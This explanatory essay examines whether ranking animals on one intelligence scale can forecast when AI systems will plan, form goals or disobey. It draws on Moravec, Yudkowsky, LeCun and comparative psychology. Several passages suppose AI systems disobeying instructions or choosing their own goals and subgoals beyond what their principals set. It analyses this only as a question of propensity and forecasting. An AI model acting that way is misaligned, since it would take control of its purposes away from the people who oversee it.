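# Does an animal intelligence ladder predict when AI systems can plan independently?

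## The animal ladder and the forecast drawn from it

An animal ladder ranks animals on one scale of intelligence, with insects near the bottom, then mice, cats and chimpanzees, and humans at the top. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to describe the progress of machines, saying that a robot has the mind of an insect or that a chatbot is not yet as clever as a cat. They often also use it to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. A chimpanzee can work out how to get food that is out of reach, and it can refuse to do what its keeper wants. On this view, an AI system that reaches the chimpanzee's rung should be able to do both, while a system on the insect's rung should be no cause for concern.

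Even if the ranking is correct, the forecast holds only if planning, forming goals and disobeying rise together along the scale, so that a mind's rung is enough to estimate its capacity for all three. Several well-known thinkers have reasoned about AI in this way, or nearly so, and they disagree sharply about how worried to be.

### From Aristotle to Romanes

The idea of an upward scale of living things is about 2,400 years old. In *The History of Animals*, Aristotle describes nature as moving from lifeless things to plants and from plants to animals in steps so small that nobody can say exactly where the line falls. He writes that some human mental qualities, such as courage and cunning, also exist in animals and differ only in amount, while for others, such as wisdom, animals have only an analogue. Only the qualities that differ in amount fit on a ladder, since an analogue is not a smaller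 quantity of the original. Aristotle also ranked animals by traits other than intelligence. In *On the Generation of Animals*, the "more perfect" animals are the hotter ones, which breathe air and bear live young.

George Romanes, a Victorian biologist and follower of Charles Darwin, turned the scale into a chart of minds with fifty levels, the first twenty-eight of which cover animals. He placed each mental faculty at the level where he thought it first appeared, next to a group of animals and the age at which a human infant reaches the same point. In the copy on Tufts University's *Animal Cognition* pages, reason first appears at level 22, with the higher crustaceans and the infant of fourteen weeks, one level above fish. Ants, bees and wasps are at level 24, above reptiles and octopuses. Tool use appears at level 27, with monkeys, cats and elephants. The top animal level, 28, contains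 apes and dogs, to which Romanes attributed "indefinite morality" and the capacity for shame and deceit.

Romanes admitted that the chart was a rough outline, that parts of it were speculation, and that dividing a mind into faculties was artificial. The chart's basic structure, which lasted longer than its details, assigns each ability a height, so readers can infer from an animal's level which abilities to expect. According to Dewey (2007), comparative psychologists took a "phylogenetic scale" of this kind for granted until about the 1930s, and William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell later attacked what remained of it.

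### Moravec's robots

Romanes had no unit of measurement, but in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2000) ranked both animals and machines by millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is one basic computer operation, such as adding two ten-digit numbers.

To convert nervous tissue into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), Moravec began with the retina, because biologists understand its circuits fairly well. His 2008 update in Scientific American, *Rise of the Robots*, gives the arithmetic. The retina checks about a million small regions of the image for an edge or a movement ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so a computer must execute a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match the retina. The retina's circuitry weighs 0.02 grams, and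 a human brain of 1,500 grams is 75,000 times heavier. Scaling by weight gives 75 million MIPS for the brain, which Moravec rounds to 100 million. He called this "a risky extrapolation", to be used until something better turned up.

With that conversion in hand, he forecast four generations of general-purpose robots.

| Robot generation | Animal compared | MIPS | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | Carries out almost any simple chore that its program covers |
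| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | Learns from reward and punishment |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearses actions in a simulation of the world |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | Abstracts and generalises |

Planning, meaning choosing actions by predicting their consequences, first appears on the monkey's rung. The mouselike robot's designers give it "conditioning modules" that send a positive signal when, for example, it finishes a job fast and a negative one when it breaks something. Over many repetitions, it comes to favour actions that were rewarded. Researchers call this model-free learning, because the robot learns the value of actions from past reward without predicting their consequences. The monkeylike robot can try an action in its simulator first, so it can learn from a mistake without making it in the kitchen.

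The 2008 article raises the lizard from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS and the guppy from the 1,000 MIPS given in 2000 to 10,000, while leaving the mouse unchanged. These discrepancies are small on a scale that covers many powers of ten. The link between computing power and planning is weaker. Moravec expected the simulators to take thousands of programmers to build, so five million MIPS would give a robot enough power to plan, but people would still have to write the software. His own history also includes cases that don't fit the ladder well. Shakey, a robot of about 1970 whose computer managed roughly a quarter of a million calculations a second, already reasoned about large blocks, though not reliably, and early AI programs reasoned abstractly almost as well as people in very narrow fields. The ladder places those abilities on its upper rungs, yet they appeared before machines had the power of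 an insect. Moravec replied that such programs manipulate symbols which mean nothing until a human interprets them. That reply supports the order of the rungs for broad, practical competence, but not for planning in a narrow field, which turned out to be a large part of machine planning.

Moravec wrote in 2008 that he would be wrong if robots still lacked some animal or human skill after their computers had the power of the whole brain.

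### Yudkowsky's line and the width of the human range

If AI is climbing a ladder of intelligence, the spacing of the rungs determines how much warning people get. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in a 2008 essay, Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*, that most people space them badly. People usually talk as if the whole scale ran from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky drew a longer line, with the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein bunched near the left end and plenty of empty space to the right. He reasoned that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ only in minor tuning, whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a different design. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged "way off on the right."

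The blogger Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, explained what Yudkowsky's spacing would mean for forecasts. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, it could reach the level of the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander had once found this convincing but now doubted it because of data that the researcher Katja Grace had collected. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made a large jump.

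Alexander tried several explanations. One, from Grace, was that harmful mutations widen the range of human ability. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, and you can learn little from the range of broken machines about how hard the machine was to design. Another was that computers hardly pass through a "human level". A self-driving car judges distances and reacts faster than any person but copes worse with ice or a deer on the road, so its average ability falls somewhere in the human range. Alexander was surprised that such averages fall in that range so often. A reader replied that people only stage contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, and not in tasks like compiling spreadsheets. That seems a good answer, and it is a problem for the ladder, because a rung that averages very high and very low abilities is a poor guide to any one of them, including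 planning.

The explanation that Alexander found hardest to dismiss keeps the ladder but places most of its length within the human range. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The nearest real measure he could find was the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (five units against two). The quotient gives no basis for choosing between these comparisons, and Yudkowsky's picture and Hofstadter's objection both depend on distances of this kind.

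Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, reopened the dispute. In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed with a critic on social media that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein. He added that AI had so far spent about five years in that stretch, under 7 per cent of its seventy-five-year history, and had arguably reached the village idiot only with OpenAI's models of 2024. Some of his readers thought he had conceded too much, since they had always taken the line to be about how far intelligence could extend above Einstein. Others argued that training on human text brings a model quickly to roughly human level but helps less beyond it, so a long stay in the human range may reflect the training method more than the width of the range. Some doubted that intelligence could be measured on a single axis, arguing that these models were below the village idiot in some respects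 and above Einstein in others.

### LeCun's house cat

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the ladder to calm fears of powerful AI. In an interview for Observer's *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), he said these fears were largely imaginary because the technology had not reached even the level of a cat. That May, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that there was an urgent need to learn to control AI systems much smarter than humans. LeCun replied that people first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He said that cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some reasoning and a capacity for planning, and that the leading AI models of the day had none of these.

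Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat* (2024) quotes the calculation behind the choice of a cat. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in total. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, reportedly had 1.76 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), in eight parts of 220 billion each. LeCun argued that something conceptually big must be missing, because the model is about the size of a cat's brain but lacks a cat's abilities. This looks very like the outcome that Moravec had said would count against him, a large enough machine that lacks an animal's skill. The sizes are only loosely comparable, though, because a living connection between neurons is far more complicated than a parameter, as the linguist Mark Liberman noted in the post. He also remarked that "smart" covers many different abilities, including summarising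 the news, which no cat can do.

In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun again compared AI with animals, telling James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, that current AI does not come close to them, "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". By his definition, a planner needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. The planner then searches for a series of actions that ends in a desired state. A pure language model, in LeCun's account, does no such search, and systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best do it only in "very primitive" form. LeCun's verdict depends a good deal on this definition, under which a system that drafts and revises a long plan in words gets little credit, however well the plan works.

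In the same interview, LeCun denied that intelligence falls on a single scale. He said human intelligence is "very specialized" and that a cheap gadget can beat most people at chess. His case against alarm is therefore better read as a claim that AI lacks particular abilities, which he illustrates with the cat.

### The argument in premises

Put together, these uses of the ladder suggest an argument that none of the three authors states in full:

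1. Minds, natural and artificial, can be ranked on one scale of intelligence.
2. Planning, goal formation and disobedience each appear at a fixed height on that scale.
3. AI systems climb the same scale, and so acquire these things in the same order as animals.
4. Therefore an AI system's rung shows when it will plan independently and when it becomes dangerous.

Moravec comes closest to holding the first three, at least for planning. Each is somewhat plausible. Brains of different animals share many parts, and more computing power helps with perception, memory and prediction. A mind that can simulate the world can use that ability both to plan and to notice when an instruction stands in the way of a goal. If abilities build on one another like this, a single scale summarizes them reasonably well.

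The second premise has two halves, and people rely on different ones. A low rung is reassuring only if the dangerous abilities never appear below a certain height, and a high rung is alarming only if they always appear by that height. A dissociation, in which one ability is strong and another weak where a single scale would predict both or neither, may refute one half without refuting the other. For example, an AI that planned well but failed at things a mouse can do would weaken the case for reassurance, while one that outdid Einstein but never disobeyed would weaken the case for alarm.

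### Planning, goals, disobedience and propensity

Testing the argument requires keeping its terms apart, since in ordinary speech a "clever" animal is one that does all of these things.

Planning means choosing actions by working out what they will lead to. A cook who starts the potatoes before the fish because potatoes take longer is planning, but a cook who does so because dinner has always gone well that way may only be repeating what worked. An observer couldn't tell the two apart on an ordinary evening, but could when something changes, such as when the potatoes come already boiled.

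Goal formation means starting to pursue an outcome that nobody set, or that one did not pursue before. For example, someone takes up running on a doctor's advice to lower their blood pressure, and two years later trains through an injury to win a race. The doctor never set the goal of winning, which now competes with the goal of lowering their blood pressure.

Disobedience is acting against an instruction that one understood and could have followed. A teenager who knows to be home by ten and has the bus fare but stays at the party is disobeying, while one who misheard the time or whose bus broke down is not. Much of the behaviour that looks like defiance in animals and AI systems may be an inability to comply.

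Propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A locksmith may be able to open every door on a street but never enter a house uninvited. A skills test would measure the locksmith's ability, but learning much about propensity requires a record of conduct, ideally including times when nobody seemed to be watching. Planning is an ability. Disobedience requires some ability, if only to understand the instruction, but whether it happens depends on propensity. The second premise is therefore a strong assumption, because it ranks both planning and disobedience on a single scale.

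LeCun has made this point against those who fear AI. In a social media post that The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports, he objected that the debate about existential risk wrongly equates intelligence with dominance, when even among humans the smartest are not the ones in charge. His objection is a reason not to infer a wish for control from intelligence alone, but it does not show that AI systems will lack that wish, which depends on how people build and train them. Moravec, who was far more relaxed about machines replacing humanity, also thought people would have to arrange for machines to be obedient. He thought that with advance planning and diligent upkeep, people could create "tame" superintelligences to protect and support them for a while. He distinguished these from "wild" ones beyond human constraint, though both kinds would be at the top of his ladder.

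### Three grades of independence

"Planning independently" can mean several things, and they differ in how much the system decides for itself.

- **Choosing steps.** Somebody else fixes the goal and the stages on the way to it, and the system works out how to carry out each stage. A delivery driver with a list of addresses in a set order still chooses the streets.
- **Choosing subgoals.** Somebody else fixes only the final goal. A couple who give a wedding planner a date and a budget leave it to the planner to decide that there must be a marquee, and that booking it comes before the invitations.
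- **Choosing final goals.** The system settles what all the planning is for.

Moravec's robots gain only part of this independence as they climb the ladder. The mouselike robot can choose some of its steps, such as whether to grip a handle from above or below, and the monkeylike robot could presumably use its simulator to work out subgoals as well. But people supply the purposes of both. Designers decide which events the mouselike robot finds rewarding. When Moravec imagines asking the monkeylike robot why there are candles on the table, it answers that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. A hundredfold increase in computing power would make either robot better at serving these purposes, but Moravec gives no reason in his forecast why it would replace them.

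LeCun expects humans to keep choosing the final goals even when AI does science better than they do. People "will still be their boss", he says, and will tell the systems what to work on. He told Manyika that the relationship would be like the one between a doctoral adviser and a student, in which the adviser names an area worth exploring and the student comes back with something interesting. This comparison is less reassuring than he makes it sound. As LeCun says himself, a doctorate is meant to make the student autonomous, and students sometimes redirect the project with an idea the adviser had not thought of. A system that is free to choose its subgoals can change what a project is about in practice while the stated final goal stays the same.

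## What it means for intelligence to be a single scale

People who say that intelligence is a single scale may mean any of three things: that of any two species, one is at least as good as the other at everything; that abilities tend to go together; or that later abilities depend on earlier ones and so come in a fixed order. A ladder fits all three claims, so they are easy to confuse. A strict rank order would make abilities go together, but abilities can go together without one, and neither pattern shows that one ability depends on another. Refuting each claim would therefore take different evidence.

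### Three readings of the ladder

In the strictest sense, a single scale of intelligence is a rank order. If chimpanzees rank above cats, then chimpanzees do at least as well as cats on every mental task, so one task on which cats reliably do better would refute the ranking. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) call this property transitivity in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, meaning that if B is more capable than A, and A solves a task, then B should solve it too.

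It seems easy to find abilities that reverse the order of two animals on an intelligence scale. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer quoted in The New Atlantis, says there is no scientific evidence for ranking a parrot, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla in ascending order. The magazine's writer adds that dogs respond to people's voices and faces in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools in ways that dogs cannot. The claim about chimpanzees is too strong. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees stayed patient with a person who was trying and failing to give them food, but grew frustrated with one who was unwilling to. Still, ranking chimpanzees above dogs on a single scale would require them to match dogs at every part of reading people, which is a demanding requirement.

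The claim that a general factor exists is weaker. It requires only that a species which does well on one test tends to do well on others, so that a single statistical dimension accounts for much of the variation in scores. It allows for many exceptions, such as the dog's talent with faces. Finding correlations near zero, or a mixture of positive and negative ones, across a broad set of tests would refute it.

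The third reading is a sequence of prerequisites. Planning might need memory, to know what tends to follow what, and self-control, to hold back the first action that comes to mind while considering others. Planning would then always come after both. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, calls such a sequence "tower-like" and gives a test for it. If Y requires X, no creature has Y without X, leaving aside creatures whose ancestors had X and lost it. A planner without self-control would refute the example, but an animal with self-control that never plans would not. The sequence also doesn't determine how much of each ability a species has, so a species that acquired every ability in the right order could still remember less than one that never learned to plan.

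Forecasts about AI rely on different interpretations of a single intelligence scale. People who use a model's high average score on other tests to infer that it can plan are assuming a general factor of intelligence. LeCun assumes that planning has a prerequisite when he argues that a system cannot really plan until it has a world model.

### Hodos and Campbell's objection

The best-known criticism of the ladder is a 1969 paper by William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell. One of their main targets was M. E. Bitterman, who had compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on the same kinds of problem. Macphail (1987) reviews the dispute in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. In one of Bitterman's problems, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches the food between them. Rats get quicker at adjusting to each switch, but Bitterman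 reported that goldfish do not. He classified each species' performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike on spatial problems and fishlike on visual ones. From this he concluded that new ways of adjusting appear earlier in spatial problems than in visual ones "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

Hodos and Campbell answered that no such scale exists. Living species are at the tips of the branches of a tree, and none is higher than another. Dewey, summarizing their view, writes that no cat ever descended from a rat and no human ever descended from a chimpanzee. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a slightly cleverer rat to think like a cat. A row of living species cannot show the stages through which intelligence evolved, because none of them is an ancestor of the next.

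Macphail thought this criticism justified, but he saw another use for such comparisons. If rats get quicker at switching and goldfish don't, while both form simple associations in much the same way, then rats must have some mechanism beyond simple association. That would be worth knowing whatever it meant for evolution. However, Bitterman later withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve, which weakens the example.

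The objection is strongest against the third reading, because people often support a sequence of prerequisites by arranging living animals in order. It is much weaker against the other two. A rank order and a general factor are claims about how species score today, and things can be ranked without a common history, as when comparing the top speeds of horses and motorcycles. Macphail rejected the ladder for a different reason. He held that experiments had failed to show any differences in intellect among non-human vertebrates, and he attributed humans' superior intellect to a special capacity for acquiring language.

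### Greenberg's reply

In *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, the psychologist Greenberg (1995) defended a modified ladder based on anagenesis and grades. Anagenesis here means progressive evolutionary change, and grades are levels of organisation that separate lineages can each reach. Two animals can belong to the same grade without being closely related, much as bats and birds both fly.

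Greenberg made "progress" less vague by identifying it with complexity, which biologists can measure by counting the types of parts in an organism. For behaviour, he used the psychologist T. C. Schneirla's ranking of animals by how flexible their behaviour is. Biological processes largely direct behaviour at the lower levels of this ranking, and psychological processes take over at the higher levels. The original scheme had five levels, with all primates at the top. Greenberg found this too crude and proposed splitting the top level into primates without language, apes with some language, and humans.

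He also denied that comparing distant relatives is absurd. He quoted the psychologist Ethel Tobach, who repeated the observation that thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would have been kept off the market if it had been tested on sea urchin eggs instead of adult mammals. This is a good argument for comparing distant relatives, but an odd one for a ladder, because the "lower" animal was the better guide to humans.

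Greenberg's reply shows that people can sort animals into grades without claiming that one descended from another. He concedes that the choice of criteria is partly subjective, and his reply gives no reason to expect any particular ability at a given grade. More complex nervous systems also need not be better in every respect. Research described by the Australian National University divides brains into five types, each suited to its purpose. The jellyfish's diffuse network is very bad at combining information, but it can survive massive damage.

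According to Macphail, grades of intelligence would be informative only if every lineage built intelligence by adding the same devices in the same order, with each device depending on all the earlier ones. Then a living animal from any branch could show what an earlier step looked like. If lineages took different paths, one species could still solve more problems than another and so count as more intelligent, but its ancestors might never have thought the way the less intelligent species does now.

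### Stage accounts that follow one lineage

A better version of the ladder follows a single line of descent, from early animals to humans. The stages on this line occurred in order, so Hodos and Campbell's objection to ladders made of evolutionary cousins does not apply to the series itself. Three accounts of this kind place planning at fairly similar points on the line.

Godfrey-Smith examines a scheme by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that sorts creatures by how they try out solutions. Darwinian creatures adapt only over generations, through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can test an action in their heads first, so they can reject a bad idea without being hurt by it. Gregorian creatures borrow solutions from others, above all through language.

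In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Tomasello focuses more on how animals control their behaviour. He describes goal-directed agents among early vertebrates, intentional agents among early mammals, rational agents among early apes and shared agency among early humans. In his account, mammals simulate possible actions before choosing one, and apes can also examine the decision itself. In experiments he reviewed in 2022, a person hid food in one of a set of tubes. Apes that had not seen where the food went bent down to look inside the tubes before choosing, while those that had seen chose almost immediately.

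*Five Breakthroughs* (Bennett, 2021) ties each stage to changes in the brain. Early animals with a left and a right side could steer towards good things and away from bad ones. Early vertebrates added model-free learning, early mammals added simulation, early primates could model minds, and early humans could speak. Bennett treats planning as part of simulation, except for planning for future needs, which arrives with the ability to model minds. A hungry mammal can imagine a route to food, but shopping for the week on a full stomach requires imagining a hunger that one doesn't yet feel.

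| Account | Stages in order | Where planning enters |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Darwinian, Skinnerian, Popperian, Gregorian creatures | Popperian creatures |
| Tomasello | Goal-directed, intentional, rational, shared agency | Intentional agency, in early mammals |
| Bennett | Steering, reinforcing, simulating, mentalizing, speaking | Simulating, in early mammals; for future needs, mentalizing, in early primates |

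Bennett gives the clearest reason for a fixed order. He compares it to television, which came after electricity because it needed it, and the first sets had to work on the voltage that homes already had. Mammals, he argues, could imagine routes only because their ancestors already had a map of space. They could learn from imagined outcomes because the basal ganglia, an older part of the brain, already learned which actions brought reward and did not have to distinguish imagined events from real ones. If he is right, planning came later because it depended on these earlier abilities.

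These accounts still need living animals as evidence, since nobody can test an early mammal. Tomasello uses lizards to represent the first kind of agent, as emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* explains. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that many fish and invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways, so it is hard to draw a line at reptiles. Moll (2016), criticising earlier work by Tomasello, warns that today's chimpanzee is no "time machine". African apes have had at least six million years to change since their last common ancestor with humans, which may not have walked on its knuckles. Hodos and Campbell's objection therefore applies again, but only to the evidence for particular stages.

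Another problem is that abilities may evolve in a different order on different branches of the evolutionary tree, as Bennett acknowledges. His account is about the human line, and he expects other lineages to have evolved some of the same abilities separately.

Godfrey-Smith checked the tower against living animals and found that its lower part holds up quite well. Very many animals can learn that one event predicts another, including a worm with 302 neurons. Fewer have been shown to learn by trial and error, and those that do also seem to belong to groups that can learn predictions. He thinks the tower splits into branches above that level, including abstraction, imitation, mental maps and reasoning about causes. Bees can form abstract rules, such as choosing the larger of two objects, and can probably map their surroundings, but they don't seem to have a rich idea of cause. Octopuses may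 imitate and map but have little use for abstraction.

Godfrey-Smith's example of causal reasoning is an animal that sees the wind shake fruit down and realises that it could do the same. In an experiment built on this pattern, two-year-old children made the inference but New Caledonian crows did not, though the crows could still learn by repeating whatever earned a reward. Godfrey-Smith suspects that testing actions in the head builds on one or more of these branches, so there may be several routes to planning. He admits that his picture depends on some animals really lacking abilities that researchers haven't yet found in them, and that a single innovation may turn out to underlie several branches.

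Where planning falls on the ladder also depends on how strictly it is defined. Dennett sometimes counted an animal as Popperian if it used any information to filter its actions before trying them, a standard that fish meet. Godfrey-Smith objects that simple conditioning would then be enough. He requires an animal to test an action's consequences internally. He is sure only that humans do this, though he thinks some mammals and birds might.

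None of the three accounts gives much reason to expect AI systems to gain abilities in the order that animals did. Bennett, in Next Big Idea Club's *What Brains of the Past Teach Us*, says that AI skipped the middle breakthroughs, going from learning by reward to language without the mammalian model of the world. If so, machines could learn language from human text without the abilities that brains needed first. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that AI developers could benefit from studying the series of agents that led to humans. They would not need that advice if AI had to follow the same series anyway.

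### The positive manifold and the first principal component

The first evidence for a general factor came from people's test scores. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on others. Researchers call it a positive manifold when every test in a set correlates positively with every other.

The first principal component is a standard way to summarise such a pattern. Researchers rescale each test's scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across test-takers, holding the overall size of the weights fixed. In a positive manifold all the weights have the same sign, so the sum resembles an overall score. Its share of the total variance shows how much of the variation one number can capture. Factor analysis is a related method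 that tries to estimate only what the tests have in common.

Both methods describe differences within a population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that Spearman's general factor is a feature of the sample and does not measure how general any one mind is. Test designers also leave out questions that everyone passes or everyone fails, because these don't separate people. An ability that every member of a species shares therefore doesn't affect the factor, however important it is. For example, nearly every adult can plan a trip to the kitchen, so testing that ability would not show how planning relates to intelligence.

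A general factor among individuals of one species need not exist among species. For example, among cars of the same model, neglected ones start badly, brake badly and use more fuel, so the measures of quality correlate. But a van carries more than a sports car and accelerates more slowly, because their designers made different trade-offs. Similarly, differences in nutrition, schooling and health can affect many of a person's abilities at once, while evolution may improve one ability in a species at the expense of another. Conversely, if brain size helps with every ability, it could produce a strong factor among species whose brains differ a thousandfold in size, but hardly any within a species, where brain size varies much less. Researchers therefore write *g* for the factor within a species and *G* for the factor between species, and test them separately.

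The same caution applies to change over time. Researchers call variables ergodic when their correlation between people is identical to their correlation within one person over time. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives height and weight as a case where the two correlations may match, since taller people tend to be heavier and a growing child also gains weight. The correlations can differ when two activities draw on the same limited resource. People with more free time may both read and run more, but on a given evening, an hour of running leaves a person less time to read.

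For intelligence, the pattern of differences between people does not seem to match the pattern of changes within one person. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* says this in its title and notes that virtually all the evidence for the usual structure of human intelligence comes from differences between people. *Beyond Structure and Change* accordingly separates the factor found across people at one time from whatever makes a person's abilities develop together. Finding such a factor across the AI models on sale this year would not, by itself, show that next year's improvements will raise every ability.

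### How often a common factor gets the order wrong

Even a strong general factor leaves room for many reversals. For example, suppose that memory, self-control and planning each have a standard deviation of one across species, and that each pair of abilities correlates at 0.7. The total variance is then 3. The first principal component weights the abilities equally and has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, which is 80 per cent of the total.

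That leaves 20 per cent of each ability's variance unexplained. The square root of 0.2 is about 0.45, so each ability typically differs from the value the component predicts by about 0.45 standard deviations.

Suppose two species are half a standard deviation apart on the component. Each ability correlates with the component at √0.8, or about 0.89, so the higher species should lead on planning by 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.45 standard deviations. But each species' planning score also varies independently around its predicted value, with a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. The difference between these two deviations has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.45, or about 0.63. The lower species plans better when that difference favours it by more than the expected lead, which is 0.45 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.71 standard deviations. On a normal curve, this happens about 24 per cent of the time.

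The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that one species' departure from its prediction is independent of the other's. Close relatives may well depart in the same direction because they inherited the same strengths, and their order would then reverse less often. A species that evolution has specialised for one task may depart much further from its prediction than a normal distribution would suggest. The component also makes the prediction look slightly more accurate than it is, because planning is one of the three abilities that go into it. If the calculation instead uses a common factor that contains only what the abilities share, the reversal rate rises to about 29 per cent.

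A rank order is less reliable than the figure of 24 per cent suggests, because it has to hold for every ability at once. Under the same assumptions, the lower species beats the higher one on at least one of the three abilities about two-thirds of the time. The chance of a reversal on planning falls to about 8 per cent when the species are one standard deviation apart, and to about 0.2 per cent when they are two apart. The scale can therefore reliably predict which of two very distant species plans better, but it will often be wrong about neighbours.

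### Single and double dissociations

A single dissociation is an unexpected gap between a strong ability and a weak one. A child who can add but can't do long division may not have one, because long division is harder than addition. A child partway up a single scale of arithmetic would show the same pattern.

A double dissociation rules out that explanation by adding the opposite case. If one child can add but not divide, and another can divide but not add, a difference in difficulty alone cannot account for both. In a double dissociation between species, one species does better than another on task A and worse on task B. If the result is reliable, it refutes a rank order for those two species. If each species wholly lacks the ability that the other has, it also shows that neither ability is a prerequisite for the other. But it does not refute a general factor, which the worked example shows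 is compatible with frequent reversals of this kind. Refuting the factor requires correlations across many species.

To show that one ability isn't a prerequisite for another, it is enough to find one animal that has the second without the first. For example, an animal that plans without self-control would show that planning doesn't need self-control. But it is hard to prove that an animal has no self-control. It may have failed the test because the experimenter used the wrong food or a signal it couldn't see well, and journals are less likely to publish failures. Engineers can disable a machine's memory and check whether it can still plan, which biologists can rarely do with an animal.

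## Whether abilities rise together across animal species

Most studies of whether abilities correlate across species have looked at primates. Deaner and colleagues (2006) give a practical reason for this in *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*. Most primates rely on sight and are good with their hands, so one testing procedure suits most of them.

### Common factors among primates

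Reader, Hager and Laland, in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: inventing something new, learning from others, using tools, deceiving others and getting at food that is hidden or enclosed. A single factor explained over 65 per cent of the variance, according to a summary by Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*

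The counts depend on what people happened to see and publish. Three genera (chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys) account for 96 per cent of recorded tool use among primates, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*. Their rates are still two to five standard deviations above the average after a correction for how much people have studied them. A few species that far above the average can produce much of a factor by themselves, so the 65 per cent may reflect the gap between these animals and other primates more than any order among the rest.

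Deaner and colleagues instead combined published laboratory experiments on nine types of task, including mazes and tangled strings, in 24 genera. According to Discover's *What are the smartest primates*, very few genera did well on one type and particularly badly on another, with great apes ranking highest and lemurs lowest.

Researchers have read this study's often-quoted figure of 85 per cent in two ways. Amici and colleagues call it the share of variance that the general factor explains. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, treat it as a prediction rate, meaning that the higher-ranked of two genera does better on a task 85 per cent of the time. The two readings are close. If scores follow a normal distribution and a task correlates with the ranking at *r*, the chance that the higher-ranked of two random genera does better on the task is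 ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. Setting this to 0.85 gives an *r* of about 0.89, which is 79 per cent of the variance. The earlier worked example of memory, self-control and planning used the same correlation. Even in this study, which is the strongest result in favour of a common factor among species, the ranking is wrong in about one comparison in seven.

Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, added social behaviour. They recorded whether each of 11 behaviours was present or absent in 129 well-studied species, then averaged the results within each of 68 genera. The first component, which explained 52 per cent of the variance, combined tool use, innovation and the rest of Reader's list with forming coalitions and policing fights. A second component, which explained 24 per cent, covered fathers' care of infants, shared child-rearing and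 joint defence of territory. Genera that scored high on this second component tended to have smaller brains, so they would rank low on a scale of brain size even though they cooperate in ways that others do not.

Shultz and Dunbar describe their first component as strongly correlated with the two earlier measures of general intelligence, Deaner's and Reader's. The correlations are statistically significant, but the component shares only about 13 or 14 per cent of its variance with each measure, while the two earlier measures share 41 per cent with each other. Noise in each measure lowers the agreement, and a yes-or-no record is coarse, but three measures of one general ability ought to rank the same genera more alike than this. Shultz and Dunbar also acknowledge that nobody knows what mental abilities the behaviours on their list require.

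### Brain size as a predictor

If species differ in some general ability, brain size might explain the difference. Researchers measure brain size either as absolute volume or as a relative size that corrects for body weight, such as the encephalisation quotient.

Shultz and Dunbar gathered 44 published analyses of primate brains and found that absolute brain size is a better guide to intelligence than brain size relative to body size. Performance on cognitive tasks and behaviour such as innovation were associated with absolute size in eight of nine analyses, with the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, in all eight analyses that included it, and with relative size in only three of nine. Relative size was a better guide to diet and pace of life. Leaf-eating primates, for example, tend to have small brains for their bodies. Shultz and Dunbar argue that correcting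 for body weight changes the question from how much information a brain can process to how much an animal of that size has invested in growing one.

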